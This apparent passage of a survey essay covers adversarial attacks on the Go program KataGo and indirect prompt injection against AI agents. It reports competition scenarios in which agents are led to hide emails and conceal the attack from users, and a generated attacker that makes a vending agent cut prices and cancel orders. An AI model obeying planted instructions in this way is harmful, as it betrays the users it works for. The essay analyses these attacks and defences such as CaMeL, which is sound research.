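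KataGo's May 2024 network had trained on positions from both attacks on the December network, yet the adversary that beat it took less compute to train than the earlier cyclic adversary (3,671 GPU days versus 4,476). Training on extra positions therefore did not reliably increase the compute needed for an attack, although the adversary's training method also changed.

The nine rounds protected KataGo more than the high win rates suggest. The separately trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But the defence seems to have weakened KataGo in ordinary play, since the network from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits.

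Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders to resist them. For an image classifier, PGD can usually find a new adversarial picture in about ten steps. In Go, finding a new attack means training another player over many games, so a defender can't train against many different attacks.

### The gift attack

One of the new attacks, the *gift attack*, did not use rings. The adversary builds a shape in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the adversary arranges the game so that this capture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which a rule called superko forbids. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

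KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's outputs did not change when the rule was altered in these positions. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study, Wu suggested that the network had generalised too far. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games, where they are harmless, and the exact version of the rule almost never affects the best move.

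The mistake becomes clear within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the cyclic one. A person could avoid it by not offering the stones.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu originally attributed the weakness to both the network's design and a lack of examples. To judge a race, a network has to estimate how many liberties a group has. In a convolutional network, information spreads from point to point, one layer at a time. Wu suggested that the network in effect passes a running count from each stone to its neighbour. If the stones to the east of a stone have three liberties in total and that stone adds one, the count passed to the west is four.

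This works for a line of stones, even if it branches. But in a ring, the count returns to where it started and keeps going, adding the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties could then appear to have twelve, so KataGo would not defend it. Wu found that breaking the ring usually removed the mistake, even when the enemy group inside remained surrounded.

A correct method would be harder for the network to learn and would rarely be useful. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings appear in fewer than 0.1% of games. Once a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started with rings on the board, the network's judgements improved greatly within two months. This supports the idea that a lack of examples was an important cause.

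The transformer's losses show that the weakness does not require a convolutional design, but design still seems to matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that also contained transformer layers. The original cyclic adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed one in 23.91%. Each network played 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring, so the games tested whether it could handle a ring, not whether it could avoid one. Ju's team also did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and every defence in Tseng's study looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it.

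The same experiment is evidence that *self-play* isn't the only cause. Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players, but the convolutional one lost most of its games. Rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples fits both results better than self-play alone.

KataGo doesn't detect its mistake in time because its search is limited. The search uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to judge where they lead. If the network rates a ring in danger of capture as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save it. With unlimited time, search would eventually find the right move, but increasing it from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, only reduced the adversary's win rate from 97.3% to 72%.

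None of this fully explains why training on one kind of ring gives so little protection against another, when people need only a few examples to grasp the general idea. Wu points out that rings can differ in size, eyes, liberties, and the state of the groups inside and outside them, so the number of combinations is enormous. An adversary needs only one combination that the network gets wrong, and it gains little by finding others.

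### A favourable setting for defence

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there than in most other settings. KataGo is far better than people at ordinary play, which was not true of many other AI systems when the team did its work. An attacker can make only legal moves. Go is also zero-sum, so a perfect player would be both as strong and as robust as possible, without the conflict between accuracy and robustness that affects image classifiers. The defenders also knew which attack to expect, and amateurs can almost always defend against it by capturing the stones inside the ring.

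The failures are strong evidence that excellent average performance does not by itself make a system robust, and that beating one adversary is little evidence that a system will beat the next. They do not show that a robust Go program is impossible. The team found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training on a much larger variety of attacks might work. Neither study tested methods that train a population of different players, which might discover rings without help. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

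The results also don't establish how robust any of the programs is. Tseng and colleagues define one measure of robustness as the least computing needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. For a share of one half, this can't exceed the computing used to train the program itself, because an identical copy would win half the time. Each successful attack lowers that upper limit. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the limit is now about 9% of the computing used to train the program, but no proof rules out an attack that needs less.

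### KataGo since 2024

In *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview that Go Magic adapted from an earlier podcast and published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because there are too many unusual cases to cover by adding examples.

KataGo's general play has continued to improve. Its training site lists a much larger network from April 2026, which became the strongest in KataGo's ratings. By August the project had also released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither source reports a test against cyclic attacks. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so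 their win rates may not apply to current networks.

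## Instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read

Someone who wants to mislead an AI agent can write almost anything, whereas a player who wants to beat KataGo can only make legal moves. An agent is a language model with tools that let it open web pages, read email, edit files or buy things. Strangers wrote much of what it reads while it carries out a person's request.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and the page's owner has added a sentence asking AI systems to recommend a particular fertiliser. The agent works for the user, so it should treat that sentence as just another part of the page. If it recommends the fertiliser anyway, it has followed an instruction from someone with no right to give it one. This is called *indirect prompt injection*, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls it agent hijacking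 in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

The possible damage depends on the agent's tools. An agent that only writes summaries can do little worse than include an advertisement, but one that can also read private email and send messages could forward the user's email to an attacker. Anthropic adds in its safety report on Claude Opus 5 that a single text on a public page can affect every agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim.

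### Commands and data

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs send them commands in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor can then change the command by typing a fragment of SQL, an attack called SQL injection. The standard fix is to send the command first, with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database works out the structure of the command before it receives the text, so it can only treat the text as a value, such as a surname.

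In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading, because language models have no boundary between commands and data. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page as one long sequence of text, and uses all of it to work out what to write next. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some of them priority. But the model learns to respect those labels from examples, whereas a database enforces the separation every time. The centre concluded that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should plan to limit the damage.

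OpenAI made a similar admission that month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), writing that prevention is known to be impossible in the general case. A commenter objected that the paper behind this claim was about a different kind of attack, and that other designs might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is reasonable, because nobody has shown that every possible model must lack this boundary, as today's models do.

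### 464 people against 13 models

The security company Gray Swan, government institutes and AI developers tested how well agents resist such attacks in a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports the results. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

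The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools such as email, worked on code, or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so that the user misses the deadline.

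In this threat model, the attacker controls a fixed part of one piece of outside data and gets only one turn. The attacker can read the conversation so far, knows exactly which action to aim for, and sees which tools the agent has already used. Real attackers would usually know much less about the agent and its user.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests to count as a success. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A separate judge then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user. Users seldom read an agent's long record of actions, so a reassuring reply can be enough to keep them from noticing the attack. Dziemian (2026) announced the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* and wrote that attackers had managed this with every model.

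The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and against Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a test of scientific knowledge, but only 4.8% of attempts against Kimi K2 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

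They describe these rates as an upper bound because the participants knew more than real attackers would. That reasoning accounts for the attackers' knowledge but not their skill, since the rates average over experts and beginners and count every experiment that a participant tried and dropped. Of the 67,634 attempts that participants thought good enough to submit for judging, 12.8% succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on a different Gray Swan test that used only very strong attacks, where a single attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. That is about nine times the competition's rate for the same model.

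### Attacks on robust models work elsewhere

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

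The team suggests that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits something basic in how all these models follow instructions. Selection may also explain part of the pattern, since only a very good attack gets past Opus 4.5, and such an attack should also do well against weaker models. Participants could also reuse attacks that had worked on another model, which would make transfer look more common. Whatever the cause, 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so the weakness is not specific to one developer's training.

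Testing a robust model on attacks that mostly broke weak models, as the ones in this collection did, will therefore make the model look safer than it is.

### When attempts are cheap

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For the lowest and highest rates in the competition, this gives:

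| Attempts | At 0.5% per attempt | At 8.5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | more than 99.9% |

An attempt may cost no more than sending an email, so the lower rate gives little protection from someone willing to send a thousand.

The formula overestimates the success of repeated attacks because it assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Attacks often fail because the scenario is hard for every attack, and later attempts are then likely to fail too. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are completely safe and attacks on the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. The true chance is about 50%, because attacks on the safe half never succeed. The results for Opus 4.5 show the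 same effect. Its success rate for a single attempt is 4.7%, from which the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but The Decoder reports 33.6% and 63%.

The formula's result can also be too low, because an attacker who sees how the agent responded to a failed attempt can improve the next one.

If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.5% chance of following its hidden instruction, the expected number that follow it is 50, whether or not their failures are linked.

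### Later rounds

The organisers held another round in the first quarter of 2026 with 28 new scenarios, and chose 1,130 attacks that worked on many models. Anthropic replayed them on its own models and its competitors':

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

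The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, and the weakest version of GPT-5.6 had 43.9%. These figures come from a company comparing its own products with its rivals', though it tested the Claude models without added safeguards, while the others may have had some. The figures also can't be compared with the first round's rates, because the scenarios and attacks were different.

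Replaying old attacks shows little about how a model handles an attacker that adapts, so Anthropic also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 7.03% of attempts and 23 scenarios. The attacker had practised on earlier models, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better, as newly trained adversaries did against each defended version of KataGo.

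In a test of web browsing, Opus 5 failed in 11 of 129 scenarios by itself and in none with Anthropic's full safeguards, which check incoming data for hidden instructions and block dangerous actions before the agent takes them. An agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still complete all 129 scenarios without failing about one time in twenty, and an attack designed specifically to pass both checks may do better than those tested. The result therefore doesn't establish that the problem is solved, a possibility suggested by The Decoder's headline.

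Progress has also been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5's resistance to prompt injection as a step backwards. Without safeguards, the model failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios, yet it was second only to Opus 5 at resisting the competition's attacks.

Further rounds followed in April, June, July and August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In November the company's model Beam was part of a public bounty programme with large prizes, in which people attack agents running in the software that customers use.

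### Training against generated attacks

OpenAI's main defence is a form of adversarial training. For an image classifier, PGD follows the gradient to find an adversarial image in about ten steps. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because nothing lies halfway between two words, so OpenAI trained a second language model to search for attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this attacker in *GPT-Red*.

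They took ordinary training tasks for agents and gave an attacker model control of one part of the data, such as the body of an email or a section of a web page. The attacker received a goal, tried versions of its attack on the defending model, saw the responses, and submitted its best version. Both models then learned by reinforcement, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The attacker earned a reward if its attack worked and kept to the rules. The defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it could not succeed by refusing to do anything.

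When trained against only one defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow style of attack. Training it against many defenders at once encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. OpenAI used about as much computing on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its recent main models. In a trial outside the training tasks, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it, also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

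In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red also found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than people had. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. In the same scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded, a lower rate than for any earlier model tested. OpenAI also replayed human-written attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, and the grader scored only one as a success, by mistake.

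Other results are less reassuring. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held whole types of task out of training and used them for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these harder tests, though some apparent failures were grading errors. In Anthropic's replay of the later round, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, barely better than the 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

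The two companies' results don't strictly conflict. They used different attacks, and GPT-5.5 already had some defence because it had trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red. But the near-perfect score is on attacks from 2025, while the small improvement is on newer attacks that the organisers picked because they worked widely. The newer attacks are probably closer to what a capable attacker would try. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness is "far from solved".

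### Limiting what the data can cause

A much simpler defence is to tell the model, in its standing instructions, to treat everything its tools return as data. Reflection AI tried this with Beam in two sets of simulated tasks. The instruction cut the attack success rate from 3.1% to 0.3% in one set and from 3.6% to zero in the other. Without an attack, Beam's task completion rate fell by 1.0 percentage point in the first set and rose by 1.7 points, or one task, in the second. All the attacks used one fixed template, and Reflection AI warns that the result doesn't cover attackers who adapt. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to each defence had defeated all 12 published defences they tested. For most of those defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

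Some researchers therefore design the system around the model so that untrusted text can't cause certain actions even if it fools the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025. It divides the work between two models:

1. *Planning.* One model sees the user's request but none of the outside data. It writes a short program that lists the steps to take.
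2. *Reading.* Another model reads the emails or web pages and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
3. *Checking.* Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Before each action it applies written rules, such as never sending a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

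The system makes its plan before opening any untrusted data, so nothing in that data can add a step. This creates nearly the same boundary between instructions and data that a database has. In the competition's email scenario, a plan for checking urgent emails would normally not include a step that marks a message as read, and the marketing email could not add one.

But the plan still uses what the reading model returns. The marketing email might cause that model to omit the contract deadline from its answer, and in the tomato example the summary might still recommend the fertiliser. CaMeL controls what the system does with information but cannot ensure that the information is true. Someone also has to write the rules. Rules that are too loose allow harmful actions, while rules that are too strict require the user's permission so often that the user may start approving everything without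 reading.

In a standard set of simulated tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without it, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. The design is poorly suited to tasks where the agent must decide what to do from what it reads, such as carrying out whatever a colleague's message asks, because nobody can write the plan in advance. The loss is still far smaller than in De Palma's comparison, where certifying an image classifier lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than 20 points. CaMeL loses less because its guarantee covers the software around the model and leaves the model unchanged. Firefox's sandbox relies on the same principle when it limits what a compromised website process can reach.

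### Is the field making progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that adversarial research on language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". Image classifiers were still difficult to defend after a decade of work, even though the task was clear, the perturbation budget was fixed and failure was simple to measure. The team says the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models.

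They are harder to define because no equivalent of $\varepsilon$ limits what an attacker may write, and because people disagree about which outputs are harmful. They are harder to solve because gradients help little with text. The strongest attacks tend to come from creative people, so a defender can't generate them automatically for training. They are harder to evaluate because researchers often use another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded, and that model makes mistakes and can be fooled too. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat.

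Part of this argument applies less to prompt injection than to attempts to extract harmful answers. Rando and colleagues concede that the attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear. Whether an agent sent an email is a matter of fact, and in most of the competition's scenarios a program checked whether the attack had succeeded. The claim that people find better attacks than machines has also weakened, since GPT-Red beat the competition's participants in the same scenarios, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. Rando and colleagues see little hope for defences with a principled foundation. That still seems right for defences that rely on the model alone, but CaMeL has such a foundation because it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

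The paper also discusses several objections to its view, including that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from a toy problem to a real one. Another objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that average cases have improved but the worst case barely has. The 2026 figures fit this distinction well. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of successful attempts in the coding test fell by more than 90%, while the number of scenarios that the attacker could break at least once fell by less than half. The smaller drop is still an improvement, so "not making any progress" is too strong a claim about prompt injection.

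The complaint about evaluation is the best supported. RobustBench scores for image classifiers can be compared from 2018 to 2024 because the images and the limit on how much an attack may change them stayed the same. The prompt injection competition uses new scenarios each round, so its success rates can't be compared across rounds. Replaying old attacks on new models would give comparable rates, but the organisers share attack data with developers to help them make their models more robust. A fall in the success rate of those attacks could therefore mean either that models have become harder to fool or that they have learned to recognise those particular attacks.
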